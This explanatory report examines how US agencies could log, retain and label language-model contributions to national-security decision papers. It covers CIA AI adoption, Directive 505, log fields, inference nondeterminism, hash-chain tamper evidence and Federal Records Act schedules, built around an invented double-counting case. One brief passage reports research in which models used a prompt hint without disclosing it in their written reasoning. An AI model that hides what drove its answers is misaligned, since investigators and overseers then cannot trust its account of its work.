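# Logging, Retaining and Labelling AI Contributions to National-Security Decisions

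## What does AI contribute to national-security decisions, and why keep a record of it?

Governments keep papers on how they decided about wars, sanctions and treaties so that courts, legislators and historians can later find out who knew what and who advised what. Intelligence analysts and government staff now use language models on material that ends up in decision papers, the memos and options papers written for officials who must choose a course of action. A language model is an AI system, such as a chatbot or drafting assistant, that responds to a user's text (the prompt) with text of its own (the output). Using one complicates the record because a model's sentences usually look just like a person's in the finished paper. An agency can respond by having its software log each use, keeping the logs and drafts as official records, citing the system as a source, or marking the text. Most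 of the law on these practices is American.

### From raw reports to an options paper

In the CIA's in-house journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pseudonym Martin describes intelligence as a kind of delegation (*AI and expertise*). A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations or watch its missile sites, so an intelligence service collects the information and does much of the interpreting. Case officers recruit sources, satellites photograph launchers, and other systems intercept communications. The resulting raw reports are often short and sometimes contradict one another.

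An analyst reads the raw reports and writes an intelligence product, a finished assessment that states its judgments and how much confidence they deserve. Most of the work happens between the reading and the writing. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, lists finding patterns, forming hypotheses, deciding between rival interpretations, bringing out dissent and building consensus.

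Policy staff in the State Department, the Pentagon or the White House then write the options memo, which covers what has happened, what the government could do about it, what each course risks and, often, which one the writer recommends. By convention, intelligence analysts don't make recommendations. Their assessment may be cut to a few sentences of background at the top of the memo, and the person who cuts it may never open the raw reports. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* complains that the alternative hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases the analyst weighed are not passed on with the document. This problem is older than AI, but when a model is also used, the steps it took can be lost too.

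AI can contribute at nearly any point in a national-security decision. In search, many systems use retrieval, in which software fetches documents and gives them to the model before it answers. If retrieval misses a report, the analyst may never learn it existed. AI can then translate and summarize documents. According to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*, the CIA's OSIRIS tool condenses large volumes of open-source data and lets analysts ask about the results through a chatbot. A model can also write a first draft, edit a human one, or compare a draft with the intelligence agencies' written standards for analysis.

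Some of these uses affect judgments more than others. Fixing commas changes little, but an edit that turns "may" into "will" changes a judgment. Pfaff, who works at the government's National Intelligence University, argues that a model has more influence earlier, when it shapes how the analyst frames the problem, and that an analyst short of time may accept its text uncritically. Pfaff relies on theories of cognition rather than measurements of analysts at work, and so explains how a model could sway a product but not how often this happens.

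The route may also get harder to trace. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes running collection, analysis and dissemination at the same time instead of in the traditional sequence. At each handover in that sequence, someone can note what a machine contributed, so an agency that adopted the proposal would have fewer opportunities to do so.

### What the CIA disclosed in April 2026

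Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, gave the fullest public statement about these uses in a speech in Washington on 9 April 2026. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* reports that he said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, which relays a Politico story on the speech, says the projects included data processing and language translation.

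Ellis also said the CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms over the next couple of years. They will sort incoming material, flag trends for a human to review, draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's tradecraft standards. Within a decade, Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents. He said the coworkers would not do analysts' thinking for them. That is hard to reconcile with having AI draft key judgments, which are the main conclusions of an assessment and the part a busy official is most likely to read.

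News outlets disagree about how much of the first report was the machine's work. Defense One wrote only that the CIA had used AI to generate it. The Decoder, summarizing Politico, called it "fully autonomous", and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) described no human involvement at all. All of them paraphrase Ellis, so the stronger wording may be the reporters' own. Somebody presumably chose the task and supplied the material. The term "intelligence report" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a finished assessment or a single piece of raw reporting that an agency circulates.

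None of these accounts identifies the report's subject, the model that produced it or the readers who received it. They leave out whether an officer checked the text before it went out, whether it was labelled with its origin, and whether the CIA kept the prompts. The figure of 300 projects is also hard to interpret, because Ellis did not say how many involve text that policymakers read. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, as saying that the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach and has to move fast.

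### One paper, four kinds of trace

An invented case helps show what a record would be for. At 02:00 an analyst on a classified network has a language model summarise eleven reports on the movements of a foreign country's missile units. The model drafts four paragraphs. The analyst rewrites two and leaves the other two unchanged. The text then goes into a two-page options paper for a 06:00 meeting at the White House.

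The meeting is a session of the National Security Council, where the President takes advice from the Vice President, the secretaries of state and defence, and other senior officials. Congress created the council in 1947, and its White House staff prepare and circulate its papers.

Now suppose two of the eleven reports describe the same convoy, seen by different sources, and the draft counts it twice. The analyst did not rewrite the paragraph containing the mistake, so at 06:00 the officials weigh their options using a missile count higher than the number the sources saw.

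A log, an official record, a source citation and a label would each help with a different part of this problem, but people who discuss safeguards often confuse them.

A log (called an audit trail in US archives guidance) is a record of prompts, outputs, settings and actions that is made automatically by software. An investigator could use a good log to compare the eleven reports with the model's first draft and the analyst's revision, and establish whether the second convoy first appeared in the model's text or the analyst's. Without a log, the investigator would have only the finished paper and the analyst's memory of a night shift.

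An official record is defined by its legal status. A federal record is recorded information that a US agency must by law keep until an approved records schedule allows its destruction. A schedule sets how long to hold each kind of record and what to do with it afterwards. The National Archives and Records Administration approves the schedules and takes custody of records with permanent value. Records of the President and White House staff are presidential records, which come under a separate law. Official records are kept for accountability, sometimes decades later, to a court, an inspector general, a congressional committee or a historian. Having a log is not enough for this, since the system may overwrite it after a few weeks. The National Archives could also keep the options paper permanently and still have no record of what happened at 02:00.

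Source citations help readers weigh the evidence. American intelligence products use a structured endnote, called a source reference citation, and may add a source descriptor, which briefly states what makes a source more or less reliable. These citations don't show how a summary combined the evidence unless the writer also cites the model. In the invented case, every endnote could correctly point to one of the eleven reports, and the convoy would still appear twice in the summary.

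A label is any visible or embedded mark showing that AI produced or shaped a text. It warns readers as they read, and in a two-page paper stripped of endnotes it may be the only sign of AI use that officials see. A line such as "drafted with AI assistance" might prompt someone to ask for the underlying reports, but it applies to the whole paper and cannot show which sentences are faulty.

Proposals for reform tend to mix these tools. Pfaff recommends that analysts separate AI contributions from human ones and describe the prompts they used, and that agencies keep audit logs to examine how AI-derived judgments led to mistakes. The analysts' disclosures are for readers of a product, while the logs are for investigators. An agency could adopt one measure and neglect the other.

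The terms for labelling AI contributions are unsettled. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026) reported in *State Department orders staff to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that in October 2026 the department told staff to write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" in emails, speeches, websites and official titles. Anyone who later searches the department's papers for machine-drafted text will need both terms.

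### Intelligence Community Directive 505

The Director of National Intelligence oversees the US intelligence community, which consists of 18 agencies and offices, including the CIA, the National Security Agency and the intelligence branches of several departments. The Director sets common rules for them through numbered directives. Jay Clayton holds the post. He also became head of a new federal AI task force in October 2026, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal AI task force* (2026).

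The intelligence community's main rules on AI are in Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Avril Haines, then the Director, signed it on 17 January 2025, three days before the change of administration. It applies to AI that intelligence agencies, or others acting for them, develop, acquire or use. Each agency must have a chief AI officer, enter its models in a shared registry and keep an inventory of certain restricted uses. The directive also has clauses on auditing AI, notifying recipients of AI-produced data, and classifying outputs.

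These duties rest on the principle that intelligence personnel remain responsible for the analysis and decisions they derive from AI. In the invented case, the analyst is responsible for the double-counted convoy even if the model introduced the error, so analysts have their own reason to want a log.

The directive has three exclusions. When an agency lawfully uses a free public tool, unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else, it must still manage risk, but most of the directive does not apply. The directive also does not apply to trials of a product before purchase, if the agency does not use the product in its operations. Finally, an intelligence office inside a larger department may disregard the directive for tools that the department supplies, if the office does not use them for intelligence purposes and the tools do not run on intelligence networks.

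A summarising tool that an analyst uses for intelligence work on a classified intelligence network fits none of these. But Directive 505 binds the intelligence community, which does not include the National Security Council's staff or the State Department's policy desks. If a policy official had used a similar model at 04:00 to draft the list of options in the options paper, the directive would ordinarily not have applied, even though that list is the part of the paper closest to the decision.

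It is not obvious whether the directive is still in force in late 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, rescinds National Security Memorandum-25, the Biden administration's 2024 policy on AI in national security, along with "associated guidance", which it does not define. Directive 505 relies on the Biden memorandum in several places. The impact assessments it requires must be consistent with that memorandum, and the community's framework for managing AI risk must incorporate the practices in the memorandum and a companion document.

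The companion document is the obvious candidate for "associated guidance". Directive 505 fits less well, because Haines issued it under the National Security Act, a later intelligence statute and a standing executive order, and did not cite the Biden memorandum as authority. NSPM-11 also orders agency heads to update their existing policies once new guidance appears, which would make little sense if those policies had already lapsed. And the directive stayed in force after Trump, on his first day back in office, revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which it still mentions. ODNI afterwards made only technical amendments, to reflect the repeal of an order on diversity.

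The public lists weakly support the same conclusion. In July 2026 ODNI's *Policies* page still included Directive 505, under a notice that all the community's policies were under review for compliance with executive direction. A list from the Federation of American Scientists, which flags rescinded directives, did not flag this one. But the community's *AI Ethics* page still offered the companion document to the Biden memorandum then, so a listing proves little about legal force.

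Directive 505 probably still binds the agencies, though with a gap where its risk framework borrowed from the Biden memorandum, since no public notice of its rescission had been found by early December 2026. It may soon be replaced. NSPM-11 set a deadline of early September for a new policy on governing AI in national security systems, and Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) reported in March that the Director's office was drafting its own framework and standards.

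It is uncertain how far a replacement would depart from the old rules. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz assess NSPM-11 separately. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds more continuity than change in it, particularly in its requirement that humans in the chain of command stay accountable. However, Horowitz doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. If Directive 505 were withdrawn, the Director would still have to maintain up-to-date rules on how the agencies buy, build and use AI, according to the summary of the statute in PolicyRisk's *Additional Responsibilities of Director of National Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Policies*.

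## What must a log hold for someone to reconstruct the AI's part later?

Suppose an inspector general asks, six months after the invented 02:00 case, how a double-counted convoy got into the options paper. Investigators would need to know what the model received, what it returned and what people then did to the text. Those facts are usually held in different systems, and some are lost within hours unless software saves them at the time.

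### Ten fields and the questions that depend on them

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a similar problem at an imaginary bank, whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank's investigators need to know which version of the model was running, which prompt templates and settings were active, and who approved them. According to the paper, that information is scattered across configuration files and email threads in many organizations.

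The table below adapts their list to the 02:00 case, using invented entries. System instructions are text that a developer or agency puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. Tool calls are requests the model makes to other software, such as a search engine.

| Field | Entry for 02:00 | Question that fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The night-desk analyst's account | Whom should investigators interview? |
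| Time | 02:00:14 | Which reports had arrived by then? |
| Prompt | A request for a four-paragraph summary with a total | Did the analyst ask for a total, or did the model volunteer one? |
| System instructions | "Mention every reported sighting" | Did the agency's own set-up encourage double counting? |
| Model version | The exact release that answered | Does this version often make the error, and who else relied on it? |
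| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, seed 4182 | How far did chance shape the wording? |
| Retrieved documents | The eleven reports as they stood at 02:00 | Could a careful reader have spotted the duplicate? |
| Tool calls | One search with 14 hits, of which the software passed on 11 | What did the model never see? |
| Output | All four paragraphs, unedited | Did the error first appear in the model's text? |
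| Human edits | Analyst rewrote paragraphs 1 and 3, left 2 and 4 | Who changed the faulty paragraph, if anyone? |

A log must hold the text of each retrieved document as it stood at retrieval, not only the title. Suppose the office that issued report seven corrected it at 03:15 to add that its convoy was the one in report four. An investigator who opened report seven the next day would see the correction and might blame the analyst for missing it, even though it wasn't there at 02:00.

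The log must also identify the model precisely. In August 2026, Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on the Pentagon's shared AI portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). An entry reading "portal chatbot" could therefore mean any of three companies' products. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also has fields for the temperature, the seed and the length of the input and output.

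However, the same standard makes the most useful fields optional. Software that follows it records prompts, outputs, system instructions and tool definitions only if someone opts in, partly because they are likely to contain sensitive information. Commercial products make similar choices. Microsoft automatically records who used its Copilot assistant, when and where, with references to the files Copilot opened. For agents that customers build in Copilot Studio, the audit log omits the full text of the conversation and keeps only an identifier for the transcript, though a separate product tries to fetch the text. An investigator with only the identifier could prove that the analyst used the tool at 02:00 but would not know what it wrote.

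Some products even let users turn the log off, according to the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*. (Whether a log is legally a record is a separate matter.)

Human edits are probably the easiest field to lose, because the analyst makes them in a word processor after the model's software has finished. An agency can recover many of them by comparing the stored output with the final paper. But if three people revised the text, the agency also needs the intermediate versions to tell who made each change.

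### Why rerunning the prompt may not recover the answer

A cheaper log might keep the prompt and the settings and regenerate the output when someone asked for it. This is unreliable.

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. If the temperature setting is above zero, the software picks at random, favouring more likely tokens. A number called the seed fixes the sequence of random draws, so nobody can reproduce them from a log that omits it. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most likely token, which in theory gives the same answer every time.

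For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting that in theory produces the same text every time. The model produced 80 different texts, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". An investigator who reran the prompt once to check one of those eight answers would almost certainly have seen the other wording.

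The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change its result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A busy server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are nearly tied, and the rest of the text can then diverge.

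Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, recorded such a tie. In one run a model ranked "know" above "have", by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another it ranked "have" above "know", by 46.65% to 46.64%. The researchers ran four models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. One was a small reasoning model, which writes out long working before it answers. Across the 12 set-ups, the standard deviation was about 9 percentage points for its score on a mathematics competition and about 9,000 tokens for the length of its responses. When they repeated the test with more precise 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations fell to zero.

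Yuan and colleagues attribute the changes in order partly to the timing of parallel computations inside the chip. Thinking Machines Lab disagrees. It ran the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip with identical results, and it attributes the changes to varying batch size. If the lab is right, an exact rerun on an ordinary server would require knowing how many other people's requests the server was handling at 02:00, and none of the fields above records that.

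Rounding can also change the results of random sampling. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding noticeably shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and that these shifts significantly affect the text when the temperature is above zero. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) therefore treats sampling and rounding as separate problems. A seed fixes the random draws, but exact repetition also needs a server whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch.

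Such servers exist. When Thinking Machines Lab fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers came out identical. In a separate speed test, the lab's improved version took 42 seconds to process a batch of requests that had previously taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, which also accepts a seed for each request. An agency that runs its own model could therefore get exact replay if it accepted slower answers. It would also have to preserve the model, the software and matching hardware, because a different chip or software version can change the result. An agency that rents a model from a company has less control, since the company may replace or retire the model.

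The log has to store the output itself, because nobody can count on regenerating it. It also has to store the retrieved documents, tool call results, system instructions and human edits, all of which can change or disappear later. Sampling settings take up only a few bytes and are worth keeping, but they can't replace the output text.

Reruns can still reveal systematic faults. If investigators gave the same model the same eleven reports 1,000 times and it double-counted the convoy in 600 of the drafts, other analysts may have encountered the same fault. But the investigators would need the stored output to know what the model wrote that night.

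### How a hash chain exposes tampering

People involved in a bad decision may want to change the log afterwards. A hash chain makes this detectable. It relies on a hash function, H, which turns any text into a short number of fixed length. With a good hash function, changing one character of the text gives an unrelated number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second text with the same number. The log stores a hash with each entry, computed from that entry and the previous hash:

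h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Ojewale and colleagues built a small logging program this way using SHA-256, a standard hash function. Its output is too long to work out by hand, but a toy version can start from 500 and, for each entry, multiply the previous hash by 37, add the entry's value and keep the last three digits. If the first entry's value is 11, then 37 × 500 + 11 = 18,511, so the first hash is 511. Suppose the reports describe 10 missile launchers, the model's draft has 14, and someone later changes the 14 to 10 to hide the error.

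| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Altered value | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reports given to the model | 11 | 511 | 11 | 511 |
| 2. Launchers in the model's draft | 14 | 921 | 10 | 917 |
| 3. Paragraphs the analyst rewrote | 2 | 079 | 2 | 931 |
| 4. Paragraphs sent to the options paper | 4 | 927 | 4 | 451 |

If the forger changes only the entry, an auditor who recomputes the chain gets 917 at entry 2, which doesn't match the 921 in the log. If the forger also replaces the last three hashes, the log is internally consistent, but it ends in 451, and anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 927, can tell that somebody rewrote it. Detecting a forger who controls the whole log therefore depends on a copy of a hash kept somewhere else.

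Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested a hash chain on a synthetic log of 10,000 entries, tampering at ten positions. The chain alone exposed every reordering but only nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed changes to the final entry because no later entry depended on that one. They closed this gap by sealing entries in batches of 100. They also had to publish each batch's summary hash outside the system, on a public blockchain, to catch a forger who fabricates an entire alternative history. They think a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for an organization's internal audits. An intelligence agency could also give the latest hash to its inspector general every hour.

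Tampering goes undetected unless someone examines the log, as *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) points out. The paper's prototype reduces the work of checking by arranging the hashes in a tree. To prove that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million, it needs a 3-kilobyte proof, while a plain chain may need an 800-megabyte trace.

A valid chain proves that the entries have not changed since the outside copy was made, but not that the log is complete. If the analyst also put a question to a second chatbot that the logging software didn't cover, no entry would exist and the chain would still check out. The chain would also preserve an entry that was false when the software wrote it. An agency can reduce the risk of missing entries by forcing all use of AI through one recorded gateway and comparing the log with the model server's own count of requests.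 Bindschaedler and colleagues, who say their recorder does not attempt completeness, suggest as future work hardware that proves the gateway is running unmodified software, though this would still miss activity outside the gateway.

### How much storage would this take?

A log that holds only text needs very little storage. If the system instructions in the 02:00 exchange run to 1,000 words, the prompt to 100, and the output and edited version to 400 each, the text totals 1,900 words. At an assumed six bytes per English word, including the space, that is about 11.4 kilobytes. The other fields and the hashes add roughly half a kilobyte, based on the 512 bytes per event that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured, for a total of about 12 kilobytes.

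The eleven reports, at 1,500 words each, add 99 kilobytes. This brings the full entry to about 111 kilobytes, nine times the size it would be without them. An analyst who had 50 such exchanges a day for 250 days a year would produce 150 megabytes of logs a year without the reports and 1.4 gigabytes with them.

The Pentagon's portal gives an idea of how large a log could get. It had more than 2 million users in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). If each user had 20 exchanges of this size a week, the text would amount to 480 gigabytes a week, or 25 terabytes a year. With documents, the total would be about 4.4 terabytes a week, or 230 a year. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach's prototype could already handle 1.1 terabytes of log a week on a single processor core, with another machine doing the digital signatures. Most of the portal's users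 were presumably not writing decision papers, so a log limited to those papers would be far smaller.

The estimate with documents is also too high in one respect, because many analysts will retrieve the same reports. The system can store each version of a report once and put only its hash in the log entries, as long as nobody deletes the stored version. But the estimate leaves out satellite images and video, which could multiply the total many times over.

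### Agents and longer logs

An agent is a model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, carries it out with a software tool and uses the result to choose the next one. Bindschaedler and colleagues describe agents that make thousands of tool calls over hours or days, and argue that these agents fail mostly through a wrong sequence of actions rather than one wrong answer.

Had an agent prepared the 02:00 draft, it might have run forty searches, discarded some reports, asked a second agent to translate others and written three drafts before the analyst saw anything. The double count could have entered at any of those steps. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder therefore saves eight things about each action:

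- the action the model proposed
- the verdict of any automatic safety check
- any human approval
- the command that ran
- what changed as a result
- the documents and earlier results it drew on
- the software versions involved
- which agent, if any, delegated the task

Recording an action this way took about 48 millionths of a second, so speed is not much of an obstacle.

A carelessly designed log can become too large. An agent typically rereads its history at every step. If each of 1,000 steps adds 2 kilobytes, a log that saves only the new material takes up 2 megabytes. A log that saves the model's whole input each time takes up 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) kilobytes, or about a gigabyte. Saving only the new material is better, but some agents shorten their history when it grows too long, and the log then has to record what they dropped. Otherwise, an investigator might assume that report four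 was still in the model's input when it read report seven.

Long logs are also hard to search. Bindschaedler and colleagues planted a failure in a synthetic log and looked for the relevant safety check. A plain text search returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search on a dedicated field found the check immediately. They wrote both the failures and the queries and compared their system with a very basic log, so the advantage may be smaller in practice.

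When several agents work together, their separate logs must also fit into one sequence. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents. When a paper passes from the CIA to White House staff, each office could run its own coordinating software, so nobody may be responsible for combining the logs.

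The Singapore Consensus also calls for developers to log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues deliberately leave out the model's written reasoning, because its form varies between models, it raises privacy concerns and some providers may forbid customers to log it. Even when logged, written reasoning is an uncertain guide to what drove the answer, so a log is better evidence of what a model wrote and did than of why. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews experiments in which models frequently based their answers on a hint in the prompt without mentioning it in their reasoning.

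### What existing duties leave open

ODNI's Directive 505 already imposes related duties on US intelligence agencies. Section D.4.c requires that AI be auditable for its performance and its compliance with guidance, and that agencies audit it periodically. Section D.4.d, which sets up the model registry, also requires them to track the provenance of AI throughout its life. Section D.7.b requires them to maintain "data traceability" between an AI system's inputs and outputs "to the maximum extent practicable".

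A federal statute, 50 U.S.C. 3334m, outranks the directive and requires the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum guidelines for evaluating models' performance. According to the text reproduced by PolicyRisk, it suggests several ways to do this, including specifying how agencies should audit models and what types of documentation auditors should receive. The statute also requires guidelines for tracking which other systems are affected when an agency retrains or retires a model. In December 2025 Congress added that the policies should apply as far as possible to publicly available models running on classified networks. These could well include the model in the 02:00 case.

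The traceability clause comes closest to what the investigators need. On a natural reading, it would require the agency to keep a link between the eleven reports and the four paragraphs, unless that was impracticable. But it doesn't require the agency to keep the reports as they stood at 02:00, and a list of titles might satisfy it. The registry could help identify the model version, but under the directive, the intelligence community's Chief AI Officer decides what each entry contains. A registry also describes models in general, so it wouldn't show which one answered a particular prompt.

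The auditing duties are weaker for reconstructing the AI's part in a decision because they concern how well a system works overall. An agency could test its summarizing tool on sample documents once a year, give the results to its auditors and arguably meet both the directive and the statute without keeping any prompts.

Neither text mentions logging the user, the time, the prompt, the system instructions, the sampling settings, the tool calls or the human edits. Neither sets a retention period for logs or requires protection against tampering. The Chief AI Officer can issue more detailed standards under Directive 505 and may have done so in guidance that isn't public. An agency could comply with the published rules and still be unable to tell whether the second convoy came from the model or the analyst.

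## When must an agency keep AI prompts, outputs and drafts?

Even if an agency's software saved every field an investigator needs, the agency could delete them a month later unless a law required it to keep them. For most US agencies, that law is the Federal Records Act. In August 2026 the National Archives explained how it applies the Act to AI. Under its approach, whether an agency must keep a model's output depends more on what people did with the text than on what the model wrote.

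### The Federal Records Act test

Two provisions matter here. Section 3101 of title 44 of the U.S. Code makes agencies create and preserve records that adequately document their policies, decisions and essential transactions. Section 3301 defines a record. Something is a federal record if it meets three conditions:

- It is recorded information, in any format.
- An agency made or received it under federal law or while doing public business.
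- The agency has preserved it, or ought to, as evidence of the government's activities or because the information is valuable.

A model's output easily meets the first condition, because any recorded information can now count. Until Congress rewrote the definition in 2014, it listed books, papers, maps, photographs and machine-readable materials, according to the notes in the U.S. Code. Text that an analyst requests on duty will usually meet the second condition too. Most disputes are about the third, because people can disagree about what an agency ought to keep. The National Archives' regulations, in the eCFR's *Creation and Maintenance of Federal Records* (2009), leave this to "the judgment of the agency".

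The same regulations limit that judgment. Agencies must require records that document "the formulation and execution of basic policies and decisions", so a record of the final decision is not enough. An agency that can't clearly tell whether something is a record should treat it as one.

An agency that set its AI tools to save nothing would have no prompts to preserve, but it could still breach its duty under section 3101 to create adequate records.

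### What the National Archives decided in August 2026

The National Archives sent its memorandum to agency records officers on 21 August 2026. Its main finding is that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record, though what people do with the material afterwards may. To decide, the National Archives tells agencies to consider whether they:

- used the material in official business
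- relied on it in making a decision
- circulated it
- integrated it into their systems
- had control over it
- must keep it to meet a business or legal obligation

The Archives does not weight the items on the list or say how many are enough. Each agency has the main responsibility for deciding.

The memorandum also lists saved prompts as likely records if employees circulate them or use them for official purposes beyond personal convenience. Its other examples of likely records are saved outputs that an agency uses in its business, AI meeting summaries that staff circulate, and models or code written by or for the agency. Its examples of likely non-records include search results that nobody acts on, private meeting notes, and commercial software such as Gemini or ChatGPT that the agency has not significantly modified.

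A prompt can also become a record because an agency may need it for legal reasons. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets the public request government documents. If FOIA staff use AI to search for the requested documents, their agency may decide to keep the prompts in the case file because it may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration.

Two scenarios illustrate the test. In the first, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI platform some questions and leaves its audit trail on in case she wants to look back. She then changes the focus of her assignment and never uses the answers, shares them or saves them in an agency system, so they are likely non-records. In the second, an agency logs everything its employees do on its AI platform. Its security office suspects someone of misusing resources, so it extracts that person's log and uses it to investigate, which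 makes the log a record.

Both are easy cases. Neither involves a model's text that someone put into a finished paper, which is what happened at 02:00.

The second scenario shows that, in the Archives' view, an agency may log all AI use without the log being a record, and it needs no approved schedule to destroy a non-record. In the 02:00 case, the inspector general began asking questions six months later. The log would have become a record when investigators captured it, but if the system had overwritten it after 30 days, the agency could say that it had never destroyed a record.

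Intelligence agencies may have less freedom than this suggests. ODNI's Directive 505 requires them to audit their AI periodically. An agency that used its prompt logs for those audits would be using them for official business, and would find it hard to call them non-records.

### Text that only a vendor holds

The Archives says an agency has not necessarily "received" text that a platform such as ChatGPT or Claude passively retains on its company's servers, unless someone downloads or captures the text in an agency system and uses it officially.

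That reasoning fits outputs better than prompts. An analyst who types a prompt on duty has made it, and the definition covers information an agency made or received. The contractor rules in the eCFR also pose a difficulty, because they treat data created for the government's use as federal records if the data fall under its legal control, even when a contractor holds them. A contract that gave an agency ownership of its employees' conversations could therefore make many of those conversations records even if no one downloaded them. Conversations on an employee's free personal account would be a harder case.

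The National Archives has been firmer about chat apps than about AI prompts. Its *Recordkeeping Requirements for Records Created on Third-Party Messaging Applications* reminds agencies that the Federal Records Act applies to records created on services such as Signal and WhatsApp, and suggests tools that capture every message. This may be partly because a Signal message goes to another person, which counts as circulation, while a prompt goes only to a machine.

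An agency can use contracts to ensure in advance that it will be able to retrieve its AI records. MRSC, which advises local governments in Washington State, says Seattle's AI policy requires any approved AI product to let the city retrieve and export all prompts and outputs.

### How soon an agency may destroy a record

An agency may destroy a record only under an approved schedule. The National Archives writes General Records Schedules for kinds of records that many agencies hold, and its *General Records Schedule 5.2* (2023) covers the two kinds most relevant to AI.

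Item 010 covers transitory records, which an agency needs only briefly, generally for less than 180 days, and can destroy when it no longer needs them. Item 020 covers intermediary records, which exist only to help create a later record. An agency can destroy these once the later record exists and it has no more business use for them.

Both items also exclude records that an agency requires "to initiate, sustain, evaluate, or provide evidence of decision-making". The August memorandum's summary omits this condition and describes an intermediary record simply as one that an agency uses to create a later record and can destroy once the later record is created. The condition still applies, because the schedule authorizes destruction and the memorandum did not change it. An analyst who read only the memorandum might wrongly conclude that any machine draft can be destroyed as soon as the final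 paper exists. The Department of Energy's *General Records Schedule (GRS) 5.2* (2022), which the department updated in August 2026, still followed the Archives' 2023 edition.

Other outputs follow the retention schedule for the type of record they become. The Archives says, "The fact that AI was used is secondary." An agency therefore keeps an email drafted by a model as long as it would keep any such email, and applies the usual schedule for a final report to one written by a model.

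### The 02:00 exchange, item by item

The table shows how these rules apply to the invented case if the analyst's agency is subject to the Act and its system saved the exchange. The White House's copy of the options paper is a presidential record and falls under a different law.

| Item | Is it a federal record? | How long must the agency keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst's prompt | Probably, because it served official business | Item 020 may allow early destruction |
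| System instructions | Probably, if the agency or its contractor wrote them as part of the software | As long as the schedule for in-house software requires |
| The commercial model | No, unless the agency significantly modified it | No requirement |
| Log of user, time, model version, settings and searches | Not until the agency uses it in its business | No minimum before then |
| The eleven reports | The issuing offices' originals are; a copy kept only for reference is not | As long as the issuing offices' schedules require |
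| The model's four paragraphs, unedited | Probably, because the analyst relied on them | Disputed |
| The analyst's revised text | Yes, once colleagues receive it for the options paper | Item 020 may apply if the paper captures everything in it |
| The agency's copy of the options paper | Yes | As long as the schedule for such papers requires |

The copies of the eleven reports may be records, because under the regulations each copy of a document can be a record, depending on how an agency uses it. The copy of report seven that the model read at 02:00, before the report was corrected at 03:15, arguably served as evidence for a decision rather than as a reference copy. Intelligence agencies also have a one-year rule for preserving sources.

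### Could the agency destroy the prompt and the machine draft?

Suppose the agency wants to delete the prompt and the summary at 07:00, an hour after the meeting began. Its lawyers could point out that the prompt existed only to produce the summary, and the summary only to help write the options paper. The National Archives' *Frequently Asked Questions about GRS 5.2, Transitory and Intermediary Records* (2023) gives similar-sounding examples of intermediary records, including queries on electronic systems used to create a later report, word-processing documents incorporated into a separate final document, and rough calculations.

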